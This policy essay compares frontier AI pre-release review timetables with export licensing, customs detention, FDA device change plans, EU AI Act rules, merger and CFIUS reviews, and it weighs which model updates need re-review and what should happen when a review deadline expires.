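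In export licensing, Commerce chairs every committee below the President, and security agencies don't always get their way. *Commerce Department under pressure for delaying export controls on Nvidia chips* (Robbins, Schmitz and Larson, 2026) reports that the department recently faced scrutiny for clearing Chinese companies to handle Nvidia chips despite the concerns of cabinet officials and intelligence agencies. A committee's decision may not be final. The Defense Department told GAO about seven licences from which BIS had removed conditions agreed by the Operating Committee. BIS acknowledged doing so for five of them and said the conditions were redundant or irrelevant. GAO recommended that BIS consult the other departments before changing conditions.

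GAO also found that departments sometimes recommended refusal only because a formal dispute would give them information that BIS hadn't shared. In a 30-day AI review, an objection made for this reason could waste a week. Giving every agency the same test results on the same day would remove the reason for it.

Four levels of appeal are too many for a 30-day review. If an AI review divided its time as export licensing does, testers would have 13 days and disputes would take the other 17. A simpler timetable could require draft recommendations on day 22 and written objections, with evidence, by day 24. If nobody objected, the review would end six days early. Otherwise, a panel of the agencies would vote by day 28, and one named official outside those agencies would settle any appeal by day 30.

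The panel should have an odd number of votes. The export Review Board had five voting members under the 1995 order, but GAO now lists only four, and the rules don't cover a tie. The developer itself should also be able to take an overdue case to the named official. Exporters can't do this, so an application can stay undecided for as long as no department complains.

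## Allowing release before the check is finished: lessons from customs

An exporter may wait months for a licence while its goods sit in a warehouse. Customs offices can't hold every import this long because the ports would soon fill up, so they let most goods through with little or no inspection. Importers send data before the goods arrive, and officers use it to pick out risky shipments. Importers can also leave a financial guarantee for money they may still owe, and auditors check some companies' records later.

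### What the WTO rules require

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) adopted these methods in the Trade Facilitation Agreement of 2013. The WTO's *Article 7* covers the release of goods:

| Paragraph | What a member must do |
|---|---|
| 7.1 | Accept documents before goods arrive, so that officials can start work early |
| 7.3 | Allow release before officials have settled the final duties and taxes, if the goods meet every other requirement |
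| 7.4 | As far as possible, concentrate checks on high-risk goods and release low-risk ones faster |
| 7.5 | Audit some companies or shipments after release, choosing them by risk |
| 7.7 | Offer benefits such as fewer inspections to "authorized operators" that meet published criteria, or to all traders |
| 7.9 | Normally release perishable goods in the shortest possible time, and give them priority for inspections |

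Under paragraph 7.3, a member may ask for a guarantee only to cover money that the importer may owe. For example, an importer can leave a deposit while officials work out whether the duty on a machine is $8,000 or $10,000. The paragraph doesn't require officials to release a machine that may be unsafe.

Perishable goods are the closest match to AI models, since both lose value while they wait. Perishgoods must still meet all regulatory requirements before release. If the delay is significant, the importer can ask in writing for the reasons, and officials must give them where practicable. A developer whose review overruns should have the same right.

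Paragraph 7.6 only encourages members to publish their average release times, and Article 7 sets no limit in hours. In the trade agreement between Britain and India, published by the UK government, each country aims to release goods within 48 hours of their arrival at customs, provided that it has all the documents, doesn't need to inspect the goods and has finished every regulatory check. A similar target for AI would cover only the models that hardly needed a review.

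### How US law limits detention

The U.S. Code's *Examination of merchandise* (19 U.S.C. 1499) lets US Customs release goods under a bond before it has finished checking them. If Customs wants to hold them, it must follow a timetable:

1. Customs has five working days after the importer presents the goods to release or detain them. If it does nothing, the goods count as detained.
2. Within another five working days, Customs must send the importer a notice. This must state that the detention has begun, the specific reason, how long it is likely to last, what tests or inquiries officials will carry out and what information might speed things up.
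3. If Customs hasn't decided within 30 days of presentation, the law treats the goods as excluded from the country.
4. The importer can then file a protest. If Customs doesn't answer within 30 days, the protest counts as denied.
5. The importer has 180 days after that to sue in the Court of International Trade.

The detailed regulation (19 CFR 151.16) comes from the U.S. Customs Service's *Detention of Merchandise* (1999). The time limit starts only when an officer can see the goods, so delivering a closed container isn't enough. Customs had proposed letting importers ask for extra time but dropped the idea because importers could correct the problem or file a protest instead. Without that option, officials also can't pressure an importer into "requesting" a delay.

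Treating silence as a refusal gives the importer a decision to challenge, which an exporter with an undecided licence application doesn't have. If Customs has refused entry, the importer must prove the refusal wrong. But if Customs still hasn't decided when the importer sues, Customs must show a good reason for the delay, or the court can order the goods released. Customs therefore has a strong reason to decide before the case reaches court.

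The process is still slow. In one case, the U.S. Court of International Trade dealt with a chemical imported by UniChem, which officials suspected of being a controlled steroid:

| Date | Event | Days since presentation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 November 2023 | UniChem presents the goods | 0 |
| 8 December 2023 | The goods count as excluded | 30 |
| 11 December 2023 | UniChem files a protest | 33 |
| 10 January 2024 | The protest counts as denied | 63 |
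| 6 February 2024 | UniChem sues | 90 |
| 10 September 2024 | Customs seizes the goods | 307 |

The 30-day limit doesn't apply when the law leaves the decision to another agency, as it does with food and medicines. In UniChem's case, the government argued that the decision belonged to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The court disagreed and let the case go ahead, pointing out that Customs had sent UniChem four notices without mentioning the DEA. A deadline for AI reviews should bind every agency involved, so that none can avoid it by saying the decision belongs to another.

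Customs can also close off this route to court by seizing the goods within 30 days. In the U.S. Court of International Trade's *Root Sciences, LLC v. The United States* (2021), Customs seized part of a cannabis-processing machine on day 30. It mailed the notice 26 days later, but the letter never arrived. Root Sciences learned of the seizure eight hours after filing its lawsuit. The court dismissed the case because goods seized within 30 days do not count as excluded, even if nobody has told the importer. Importers must challenge a seizure by a different procedure. An AI law could prevent this by treating a decision as made only on the day the developer receives it.

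Even an importer who protests on day 30 can't sue until day 60, and by then the median AI model has lost its lead. AI reviews could treat a missed deadline as a refusal, but the developer would need an appeal within days.

US law also lets importers pay an accredited private laboratory to test a sample. Customs must accept the results if it has none of its own, but it can still run its own tests. A laboratory that colludes with an importer to falsify results can be fined up to $100,000 and made to repay lost revenue. A similar scheme could help when government AI testers are busy, though a $100,000 fine would do little to deter a company launching a frontier model.

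### Results from countries that inspected less

Albania cut physical inspections from 42% of import shipments in 2007 to 12% in 2012 (Hillberry, 2015, *Does trade facilitation facilitate trade?*). By then, it had begun using software to predict which shipments might break the rules. Goods spent less time in customs, the waiting time became more predictable, and companies saved about $12 million in 2012.

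*Trade Effects of Customs Reform* (Fernandes, Hillberry and Mendoza Alcántara, 2021) provides fairly good evidence that inspecting less increases trade, because it relied on the element of chance in inspections, as the Uruguayan study did.

Cichocki (2016) reported that in Zambia, 59% of shipments went through with minimal intervention and another 5% were due for an audit after release. Officers reviewed the documents for 19% and physically inspected 18%.

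Release times have fallen elsewhere too. *Timing Trade, Syncing Systems* (Singla, 2026) reports that the time to clear sea cargo in Japan fell from 7 days in 1991 to 2.6 days in 2009. At India's seaports, the average fell from 108 hours in 2021 to 79 in 2025, still above the target of 48. India's trusted-trader scheme has nearly 6,000 businesses, but India also moved much of its customs work online, so the scheme's effect is unclear. In Australia, officials finished the paperwork for sea cargo an average of 0.3 days before it arrived.

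Customs reforms can also fail. The Philippines planned to cut import clearance time from about 120 hours to 80 by 2025, partly by better selecting risky shipments for inspection. The Manila Bulletin (2026) reported that the World Bank scrapped its loan for the project after years of delays and legal problems.

None of these figures measures how many illegal goods got through. Hillberry warns that a country with high tariffs might miss more than Albania, which had already lowered its tariffs and so given importers less reason to cheat. In *Government Analytics Using Customs Data*, Duhaut cautions customs offices against measuring some goals and neglecting others.

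Customs can use random checks, which paragraph 7.4 allows, to estimate how many violations officers miss. Suppose customs classes 10,000 shipments as low-risk, inspects 500 of them at random and finds 10 violations. At that rate, the other 9,500 contain about 190 undetected violations.

Random checks work much less well for AI because there are so few models. If a reviewer checked five supposedly low-risk models at random and found no serious flaws, as many as 45% of such models could still have them. To be 95% sure the share was below 5%, the reviewer would need 59 clean results in a row, more than the 37 major models that five leading developers might release in a year.

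### Starting early and choosing what to check

AI developers can do the equivalent of sending documents ahead by giving testers early access to checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training. Importers' documents describe finished goods, but a checkpoint may lack abilities that the final model has. Testers can still use it to build their software and find out which tests matter. In the earlier example, doing the five days of setup on a checkpoint would cut the best review length from 21 days to 16. Testers could then repeat the most important tests on the final model, and start again if the results had changed much.

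The disadvantage is that more people have access to an unreleased model for longer, which makes theft or leaks more likely.

To select models by risk, a reviewer could look at how much computing power went into a model, how well it does on hacking and biology tests, and whether the public will be able to download it. Executive Order 14409 already selects models by their cyber abilities, but the framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models, which are the hardest to withdraw. Yet in July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6, according to a CNBC report republished by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A voluntary American scheme could do little about a Chinese model, but it could cover American open-weight developers.

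A trusted-developer scheme would be riskier than a trusted-trader scheme. A company that has correctly declared a thousand containers of shoes will probably do the same with the next one, but a developer's good record is weak evidence of what its next model can do. A reviewer could reasonably ask a developer with a good record for less paperwork, but shouldn't skip the tests. The scheme could also favour established companies, since a new developer has no record. Under the WTO's rules, the criteria for authorised operators must not, as far as possible, restrict small and medium-sized businesses.

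### Staged release and what it can't undo

If a staged release begins before the review ends, the developer must be able to withdraw the model. It can switch off a hosted model, which runs on computers it controls. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Anthropic did this with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Switching a model off prevents further use but doesn't undo attacks already carried out with it.

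Nobody can recall an open-weight model's files, or weights, after publication. Copies spread quickly, and the developer can't monitor how people use them. The review should therefore finish before publication. The developer could still stage the release by hosting the model for 30 days first and publishing the weights only if no serious problem appears. Reviewers would also need to test a version without safeguards, since people who download a model can retrain it to remove them.

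A financial guarantee is a poor substitute for a finished review. Customs asks for one when the worst outcome is unpaid money, which the guarantee can cover. In the earlier example, a model earns its developer an extra $4 million a day, so the developer would gain $120 million by ignoring a withdrawal order for 30 days. A deposit somewhat larger than that could remove the temptation, but it would cover only about 0.6% of the $20 billion in harm assumed in the review-length example, and it couldn't bring back anyone who died. A large developer could also afford the deposit much more easily than a small one.

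The best argument for staged release is that defenders can start fixing software flaws sooner. In the earlier timetable under Executive Order 14409, partners got a model on 31 March and the public got it on 12 May. If partners got it on 15 March instead, after the reviewer's first findings, and still had six weeks with it, the public could have it on 26 April, so both groups would gain 16 days. If the reviewer then found a dangerous flaw in the model on 20 March, the developer would have to withdraw it from a few organisations rather than from millions of people.

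However, a small group won't reveal every problem. If partners have 200,000 conversations with a model and a failure happens once in a million, they have about an 18% chance of seeing it at all. Banks and utilities testing their own defences are also unlikely to use a model as criminals would. Monitoring therefore has to continue after the public launch, and developers and reviewers should agree beforehand on who can order a withdrawal and how quickly it must happen. Under the WTO's rules, customs should use audit results when choosing what to inspect next, and an AI reviewer could use incident reports in the same way.

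A partner stage, such as the one OpenAI accepted for GPT-5.6, can itself become a delay, so it needs an end date.

### Who gets a new model first

Besides fixing their own software flaws, the first organisations to use a model may build products or cut costs before their competitors can. If a model is the best available for 49 days from the start of a six-week partner stage, the public has it for only the last seven.

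According to the CNBC report, Anthropic and OpenAI used to choose these organisations themselves and often included large business customers. The lists now reportedly need government approval. A person familiar with Gold Eagle, a programme the administration launched in July 2026 to find and fix software flaws, told CNBC that the programme would put the White House in charge of these decisions.

The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reported that membership of the trusted-partner programme was highly sought after in corporate America, but that nobody outside the administration clearly understood how the programme worked. The unpublished review framework raises a similar problem. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that officials largely left smaller and open-source developers out of their August briefings on the framework.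 More than 25 organisations from left and right have asked the White House to publish it.

Developers have a reason to choose their best customers, and officials could favour political allies, so changing who picks the partners doesn't solve the problem. Published criteria, which the WTO requires for authorised operators, would help. If one large bank qualifies because an attack on it would disrupt payments, other banks of that size should get the model on the same day. The developer could also limit early use to security work and check the logs for anything else, which would reduce the partners' head start over rivals in building products. The partners' names could stay secret if publishing them would make the partners targets for hackers, but an outside auditor should be able to compare the list with the criteria.

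## Deciding which model updates need a new review

A developer can keep changing a model after a reviewer has received it, especially if the release happens in stages. It may train the model further, connect it to new tools, let it use more computing power on each answer or alter the filters that block dangerous requests. Any of these changes can make the model more dangerous. The review may never end if the reviewer starts again after each change, but a reviewer who ignores them all may report on a version that nobody will use.

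Brundage and colleagues note that there is no agreed threshold for how much an AI model must change after launch before it needs a new assessment. Financial auditors, by contrast, have thresholds for which errors are large enough to matter.

### What could trigger a new review

| Trigger | Risky changes it can miss | Harmless changes it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Cheap further training, new tools, weaker filters | A long training run that only improves translation |
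| Measured ability | Abilities nobody tests for, weaker filters | A small gain that is really chance |
| Type of change | Anything not on the list | A new tool that only does arithmetic |
| Type of release | Changes to a model already on sale | Publishing the weights of a weak model |

Compute is the easiest trigger to apply because developers know the figure before training starts. But *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points out that developers can keep a model just under a threshold, and that later training can add abilities while using too little compute to cross it. Suppose a model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train and further training adds 5%. The total is 9.45 × 10²⁵, still below the 10²⁶ threshold in the California and New York laws, even if the extra training taught the model to break into networks. Once a model has passed the threshold, reviewers can't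 use the total to tell a major update from a trivial one.

Measured ability, which Executive Order 14409 uses for hacking, is closer to what a reviewer wants to know, but small changes in it are hard to detect. If two versions each succeed in about half of 80 attempts, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 15 percentage points. Reducing it to five points takes about 770 attempts with each version. Ability tests on a version without safeguards also can't show whether the developer has weakened the filters on the public version.

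A list of change types is easy to use, since the developer can consult it before anyone runs a test. But one type can include both trivial and serious changes. For example, giving a model a calculator and giving it full control of a computer both count as adding "new tools". De Mooy also warns that risks increasingly come from several models working together, so a developer could create a new danger by changing how its agents cooperate, without changing any of the models.

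The type of release matters most as a trigger for a new review when a developer is about to publish a model's weights, because it can't take them back. But this trigger doesn't cover a hosted model that changes every month.

De Mooy recommends using compute or ability only as a first screen, and also testing for dangerous abilities, checking for significant later training, and considering how the developer releases the model and how many people use it. A reviewer could require developers to report every change on a broad list, then use a short test to decide which changes need a full review.

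### Changes agreed in advance: the FDA's plans for medical devices

Makers of medical devices that use AI often want to retrain them on new data. A significant change normally needs a new application to the FDA, and the median clearance time for AI devices cleared in 2025 was 142 days, according to Innolitics' *2025 Year in Review*. Under a 2022 law, a maker can avoid a new application for some planned changes by agreeing a predetermined change control plan with the FDA, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains.

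The maker submits the plan with its application for the device, and the FDA reviews the two together. The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar transcript, describes three parts:

- a list of the specific changes the maker intends to make;
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each change, with pass marks set in advance;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

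If a change is on the list and passes its tests, the maker can release it without asking the FDA again, but must keep a record. If the change isn't on the list, or the maker doesn't follow the protocol, the ordinary rules apply and the maker will probably need a new application. The plan must keep the device within its intended use.

One of the FDA's examples is an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan lets the maker retrain the software to work faster, as long as accuracy stays above a set level. The maker makes the software 20% faster with equivalent accuracy and can release the update. Later, the maker wants to use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug. The plan doesn't mention this change, which could affect safety, so the maker has to apply again.

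*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a lung disease. The new version had to meet the same overall accuracy targets as the original. The maker also checked that the update did no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients, and kept the test patients' data out of training.

Few makers use these plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices (5.4%) the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one. Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who did the count, didn't identify what stopped other makers from using the plans. Innolitics, a consultancy, found plans in 30 of 295 clearances (10%) in 2025, so use may be growing, though the two counts cover different sets of devices. One possible obstacle is that a maker has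 to know which changes it will want before the device goes on sale.

That would be a bigger obstacle for a developer of frontier models. A device that looks for cancer has one purpose, and its maker can measure its accuracy. A general-purpose model may become better at hacking when its developer meant only to make it better at programming. A plan for such a model would need pass marks for the main dangers as well as for the intended improvement. The plan might allow the developer to make the model faster or correct factual errors, as long as its hacking score didn't rise and its filters still blocked as many dangerous requests. Training meant to help the model work alone for longer would need a new review.

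### What counts as a new model in Europe

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These systems need a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change after launch that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that may affect whether the system complies with the Act. A change in the system's intended purpose also counts. Recital 128 of the Act gives a new operating system as an example of a change that may qualify. Changes that result from a system learning after launch don't count if the provider set them out and assessed them beforehand.

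*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how much detail the provider must give in advance. There is also little experience to learn from, because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026).

General-purpose models come under different rules. A model legally remains the same model however much its developer retrains it, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). Another company that modifies the model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from Technology's Legal Edge, reports that the Commission expects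 few current modifications to reach that level. A company that used 1% of the original compute to remove an open-weight model's refusals would probably fall far below it.

The EU's Code of Practice, as given in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires developers who sign it to update their risk assessment when a change materially undermines their reasons for considering the model safe. Further training, new tools and more computing power per answer can have this effect. If the developer made the change on purpose, it must finish updating the assessment before releasing the change, though it can reuse earlier results that still apply.

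The Code also allows a lighter assessment for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, normally one that has already had a full assessment. The new model must not score higher than the reference model on quick tests of general and dangerous abilities, except for minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause harm, or know of any difference that would make harm materially more likely. The developer makes this comparison separately for each risk, so an update could qualify for the lighter assessment on biological weapons and still need full testing for hacking.

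A model that qualifies doesn't need outside evaluators. This seems reasonable for a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model, but few flagship updates should qualify because developers usually release them to raise scores. The main weakness is that the developer makes the comparison itself. The developer also has six months to find a new reference model or complete the full assessment if the original turns out to be unsafe, and it may have replaced the update several times by then.

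### Counting the days under review

Suppose a developer releases one new base model and six updates in a year. The comparison test in the last row checks each update against a model that has already had a full review.

| Rule | Base model | Six updates | Total days under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every change gets 30 days | 30 | 180 | 210 |
| Only the base model gets a review | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Updates get a 5-day comparison test | 30 | 30 | 60 |

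If one update fails the comparison and then gets a full 30-day review, the last total rises to 90 days. The comparison test saves time unless at least five of the six updates fail.

The 180 days are time under review, and the net delay may be shorter. But an update that takes two weeks to make leaves developers little to work on during a 30-day review, so most of the 180 days would probably delay releases. Developers could respond by combining their updates into one or two large ones, which would make it harder to tell which change caused a problem.

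Reviewing only the base model is quick but leaves its updates unchecked. If each update has a 1% chance of adding a serious flaw, there is a 5.9% chance that at least one of the six will add one. That is slightly more than the 5% chance assumed earlier for a new model before its review.

The earlier formula for the best review length also supports a short test for updates. If the chance of a serious flaw is 1% instead of 5%, and a day's delay costs $10 million instead of $20 million because customers still have the previous version, the best length with the better tests is about seven days. Five days is therefore a sensible starting point if testers can reuse the software they built for the base model.

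Urgent safety fixes should be an exception. If a developer finds that criminals could get past its filters, holding the repair for even five days leaves the weaker version on sale. The developer could release the fix at once and let the reviewer test it afterwards, as long as the fix changes only the safeguards. Without that limit, developers could call any update a safety fix.

### Splitting a large change into small ones

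A developer can avoid a review by splitting a large change into several that each fall below the trigger. Suppose the rule requires a full review when a model's success rate on hacking tasks rises by more than 10 percentage points. The base model succeeds 30% of the time, and each of six updates over the next year adds eight points. If the reviewer compares each update with the previous version, none triggers a review, even though the final model succeeds 78% of the time.

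The remedy is to compare each update with the last version that had a full review. The second update is then 16 points above the base model and gets a full review, as do the fourth and the sixth. The total delay rises from 60 days to 150, which is a lot for a developer that was only making steady progress, but the model has become much more dangerous whether or not the developer meant to avoid a review.

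The FDA uses a similar safeguard. Device makers must compare each planned change with the unmodified device and assess the combined effect of all the changes. When a maker seeks clearance by showing that its device is equivalent to an existing one, it must compare its device with the existing one as it was before any changes made under a plan.

The Code of Practice also appears to prevent long chains of comparisons, because a model that qualified through a lighter assessment can't normally serve as the reference for the next one. Models already on the market when the Code came out in July 2025 are an exception and can be references without a full assessment. The exception matters less as time passes, since few new frontier models would score as low as those did.

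Compute triggers also need to count further training cumulatively. If two rounds each use 20% of the original compute, neither reaches a one-third threshold on its own, although together they use 40%.

### Testing one version and releasing another

System cards and evaluators' reports show that testers often work on models that are still changing. For instance, Apollo Research received two versions of Claude Opus 4.6, and SecureBio received two of GPT-5.5. Test results are therefore hard to interpret unless the report identifies the version tested, though the changes don't show that the released models were more dangerous than the tested ones.

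Some differences between the tested and public versions are deliberate. Under the Code, developers should give evaluators the version with the fewest safeguards. Testing that version can't show how well the public version's filters work, so evaluators need the public version too.

If testers find a flaw and the developer fixes it, the released model differs from the one they tested, and the fix may have caused a new problem. The reviewer should therefore reserve the last few days of the review to repeat the tests the model failed and a sample of those it passed.

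Brundage and colleagues propose that a certificate should specify the model version, its safety settings and the way customers will use it, and should stop being valid when any of these changes materially. To identify the model version, a developer could give the reviewer a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if any number in them changes. If the hash at launch differs from the one in the review, the developer would have to explain the change and submit the new version for a comparison test.

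A hash shows that something has changed but not whether the change matters. It also doesn't cover filters, tools or the standing instructions that a developer gives a hosted model, so the developer would have to list those separately. The reviewer could check the list by running the same automated tests on the public version on launch day and weekly afterwards. If the results differed by more than chance would explain, the reviewer could ask the developer what had changed.

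## Deciding what happens when the time runs out

Some reviews will reach their deadline without a decision, however well the reviewer plans. The default on expiry is the legal result of missing that deadline. Executive Order 14409 doesn't set a default, but lawmakers elsewhere have used four: the product counts as approved, it counts as refused, the case goes to a more senior official, or the missed deadline has no legal effect.

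### Four defaults and who pays for a slow reviewer

| Default | Who bears the cost of a slow reviewer | What the reviewer may do near the deadline | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The public, which gets an unchecked product | Refuse, or press for more time | Answer questions slowly |
| Refusal | The developer and its customers | Let hard cases lapse without giving reasons | Answer quickly and prepare an appeal |
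| Escalation | Senior officials, and the developer for the extra days | Pass unpopular decisions upwards | Lobby the senior officials |
| No legal effect | Whoever needs the decision | Work on something else | Wait, complain or go ahead without an answer |

Under approval by default, a late reviewer can also lose the power to set conditions. A Florida state department had 180 days to decide on an application, missed the limit and then tried to attach a condition. The Florida District Court of Appeal (1982) rejected the condition because the default put the applicants in the same position as an approval on time. Under this rule, an AI reviewer with a 30-day limit couldn't demand stronger filters on day 31, even if it had found a weakness on day 29.

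Treating a late decision as a refusal helps a developer only if the developer can then appeal, as importers can when US Customs fails to release their goods. In New South Wales, a builder can treat an application as refused if the local council hasn't decided it, commonly after 40 days, and take it to a specialist court, according to Mondaq's *Deemed refusal after 40 business days*. Escalating a late decision to a senior official works only if that official also has a deadline, and in export licensing the President has none.

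A deadline with no legal effect is easy to miss. Sylvester (2024) reports that US federal agencies missed more than 1,400 of the deadlines that Congress set between 1995 and 2014, over half the total. In a voluntary AI review, though, a missed deadline may favour the developer, which can legally release its model the next day with the tests unfinished.

### Merger control and the right to close after 30 days

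The closest parallel to a 30-day AI review is the US system for checking mergers. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then wait, usually for 30 days. The two agencies use part of that time to decide which of them will handle the case, and only then can that agency start collecting non-public information. Reviews under the US AI framework could lose time the same way, since it reportedly puts no single office in charge.

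The FTC explains that the agency reviewing a merger can end the waiting period early, let it expire or issue a "second request" for more information. If the period expires, the companies can close their deal. To stop them, the agency must ask a federal court for an injunction, so a slow reviewer has to do more work to block a merger than to allow one.

A second request extends the waiting period until 30 days after the companies have supplied what the agency asked for, according to the FTC's *Reporter Resources*. The agency can then drop the case, agree conditions, go to court or file a complaint in its own tribunal. Suppose two companies notify the agency of a merger on 1 March, receive a second request on 31 March and take until 30 June to answer it. They can't complete the merger until 30 July, 151 days after they notified. An extension of AI review built this way would last longer than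 most competitive leads, so the reviewer would need a fixed end date and a short list of questions.

It would also need the power to end an extension early. Petrizzi and Johnson, of the FTC, point out that an agency may conclude that a merger is harmless while the companies are still gathering documents. Unless the agency acts, the companies have to finish answering questions that no longer matter.

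In 2021, facing what it called a "tidal wave" of merger filings, the FTC began sending letters to companies whose deals it couldn't fully investigate in time (FTC 2021). The letters warned that the investigation remained open and that the FTC might later find the deal unlawful. Steptoe's *The FTC Inserts More Uncertainty Into the HSR Review Process* noted that this was already the law. Companies may close a deal once the wait expires, but the FTC can still challenge it afterwards.

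The FTC sent 204 of these letters between June 2021 and July 2022, covering about 2.6% of the mergers notified, and had not undone any of the deals by the time of Bloomberg's count, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Issues Warning Letters to Pfizer, Thermo Fisher and Others*. The deals may all have been harmless, but it seems at least as likely that the FTC seldom found time to go back to them. Mergers are also hard to undo once the companies have combined their staff and factories. A developer can switch off a hosted AI model in minutes, so a later check would have more force in AI.

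Companies can avoid a second request by withdrawing their notification and refiling it within two business days, which starts another 30-day wait. They can do this once without paying a new fee, but only before the first wait ends and before the agency issues a second request, according to the FTC's *Withdraw and refile procedures tip sheet* (2025). The FTC says the extra month has sometimes removed the need for a second request or at least narrowed it. Refiling is formally voluntary, but a company facing a request that could take months to answer will usually prefer to wait 30 more days.

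### Foreign investment reviews run to their limits

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies chaired by the Treasury, checks foreign investments for national security risks. It has 45 days for a review and another 45 for an investigation, which it can extend once by 15 days in extraordinary circumstances. If it refers the case to the President, he has 15 days to decide, for a total of up to 120 days, and must announce the decision publicly.

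CFIUS uses nearly all the time it has. In 2025, the median case took 45 days if it closed in the first stage and 91 days if it closed in the second. The second figure is one day over the 90-day limit because a deadline that falls on a weekend moves to the next working day. Short-form filings have a 30-day limit, and their median was 30 days. The simpler explanation is that officials plan their work around the deadline, though they may need all of that time. Developers should expect a review with a 30-day limit to take 30 days unless reviewers have an incentive to finish sooner.

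When time runs short, companies often withdraw their CFIUS notices and refile. They did so with 51 of the 207 full notices in 2025, or 25%, up from 20% in 2024 and 18% in 2023. Refiling gives both sides more time to work out conditions that would make the deal acceptable, according to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2026). A deal refiled on day 90 can face another 90 days of review, so it may take 180 days without anyone missing a deadline. CFIUS used the formal 15-day extension only eight times, probably because it has to find extraordinary circumstances first. If an AI law allowed one extension for good reasons but also let developers resubmit, reviewers would probably ask them to resubmit instead of using the extension.

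Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) points out that the official figures count only days when the clock was running. Three lapses in government funding stopped the clock for more than 120 days in total, which is as long as the entire process is supposed to take.

CFIUS can also end a 30-day filing without making a decision. Of 140 such filings in 2025, it cleared 92 and asked for a full notice in 36. In another 11 it said that it couldn't reach a conclusion, which lawyers call the "shoulder shrug", according to A&O Shearman's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*. A cleared deal gets a "safe harbor", so CFIUS won't normally reopen it unless the companies misled officials or broke their conditions. A deal with an inconclusive result has no such protection, and CFIUS's power to call in a deal never expires, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report*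 (2026) notes. If an AI reviewer were allowed to answer "inconclusive", it could meet every deadline while leaving developers no better informed.

### What happens when silence means approval

In *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (2008), Gersen and O'Connell found that deadlines made US agencies only modestly faster. Agencies under a deadline more often issued "interim final" rules, which take effect before the public has commented. Gersen and O'Connell also warn that deadlines pull staff away from work without deadlines. This evidence is mostly about writing regulations, which takes much longer than testing a model, but an AI reviewer short of time could take a similar shortcut by leaving out outside experts.

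The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, has used two defaults for mobile phone masts. In 2009 it set time limits for local authorities, including 90 days for adding equipment to an existing structure (Thompson, Toller and Davidson, 2009, *FCC Sets Timelines on Wireless Siting Applications*). It added limits for small antennas in 2018. Local authorities now have between 60 and 150 days, depending on the equipment and whether the structure is new.

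Under the FCC's *Reasonable periods of time to act on siting applications* (2021), an authority that misses one of these limits is presumed to have taken unreasonably long, but the company still has no permit. For certain changes to existing masts, silence counts as approval. The approval takes effect only when the company notifies the authority in writing, so officials know about it. The rules also stop an authority from using a second notice of missing documents to ask for ones it left out of the first.

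The stronger default thus applies to small changes. An AI law could likewise grant approval by default to an update that has passed its comparison test, but not to a new flagship model.

European lawmakers have also limited when silence counts as consent. Under the EU's 2006 Services Directive, a business permit is generally treated as granted if officials don't decide in time, but countries can choose another rule to protect the public interest. Officials can extend the deadline once, and must justify the extension before the original time runs out. In 2013, France made approval the general rule when officials don't respond, with exceptions for national security and public order. A frontier AI review would probably fall under exceptions like these.

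Reviewers can also refuse an application before the deadline so that their silence doesn't become approval. Under the US Clean Water Act, a state loses its say over a dam's federal licence if it doesn't act on a request for certification within a year. California's water board denied requests for two hydroelectric projects "without prejudice", which left the applicants free to apply again. In *Turlock Irrigation District v. FERC* (2022), a federal appeals court held that the denials counted as acting in time. Such a refusal may be honest, since the reviewer may lack information it needs, but it also gives the reviewer another year when the applicant reapplies.

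Defensive refusals are hard to count because on paper they look like any other refusal. A reviewer can also ask the applicant for more time. Pennsylvania's planning law lets applicants agree in writing to extend most deadlines, according to the law firm Babst Calland, and an applicant who otherwise expects a refusal has little reason to say no. Defensive refusals and extensions both make approval by default weaker in practice than it looks in the statute.

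### De Mooy's proposal for release at expiry

In August 2026, De Mooy proposed a rule for US model reviews. A review would have a maximum length, and the developer could release the model when time ran out. To keep a model back any longer, the government would have to invoke a defined legal authority and state its basis. Every review would end in one of five ways:

- the developer may proceed;
- it may proceed with conditions;
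- it may release the model to a limited group;
- it must wait for a bounded period while the reviewer gets more evidence;
- the government restricts the model under a named legal authority.

Each outcome would need written reasons tied to published standards, with only narrow redactions for national security. The developer could appeal to a different part of the government, and any restriction would have to include the steps the developer could take to end it. De Mooy also wants a public log of extensions and a requirement to notify Congress or an inspector general if the reviewer stops reporting on its work.

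The closed list improves on CFIUS because it rules out the "shoulder shrug", a response that reaches no decision. Its weak point is the fourth outcome, a bounded delay. "Bounded" could mean five days or 90, and the list doesn't prevent a second delay after the first, so the law would need to limit both the length and the number of delays.

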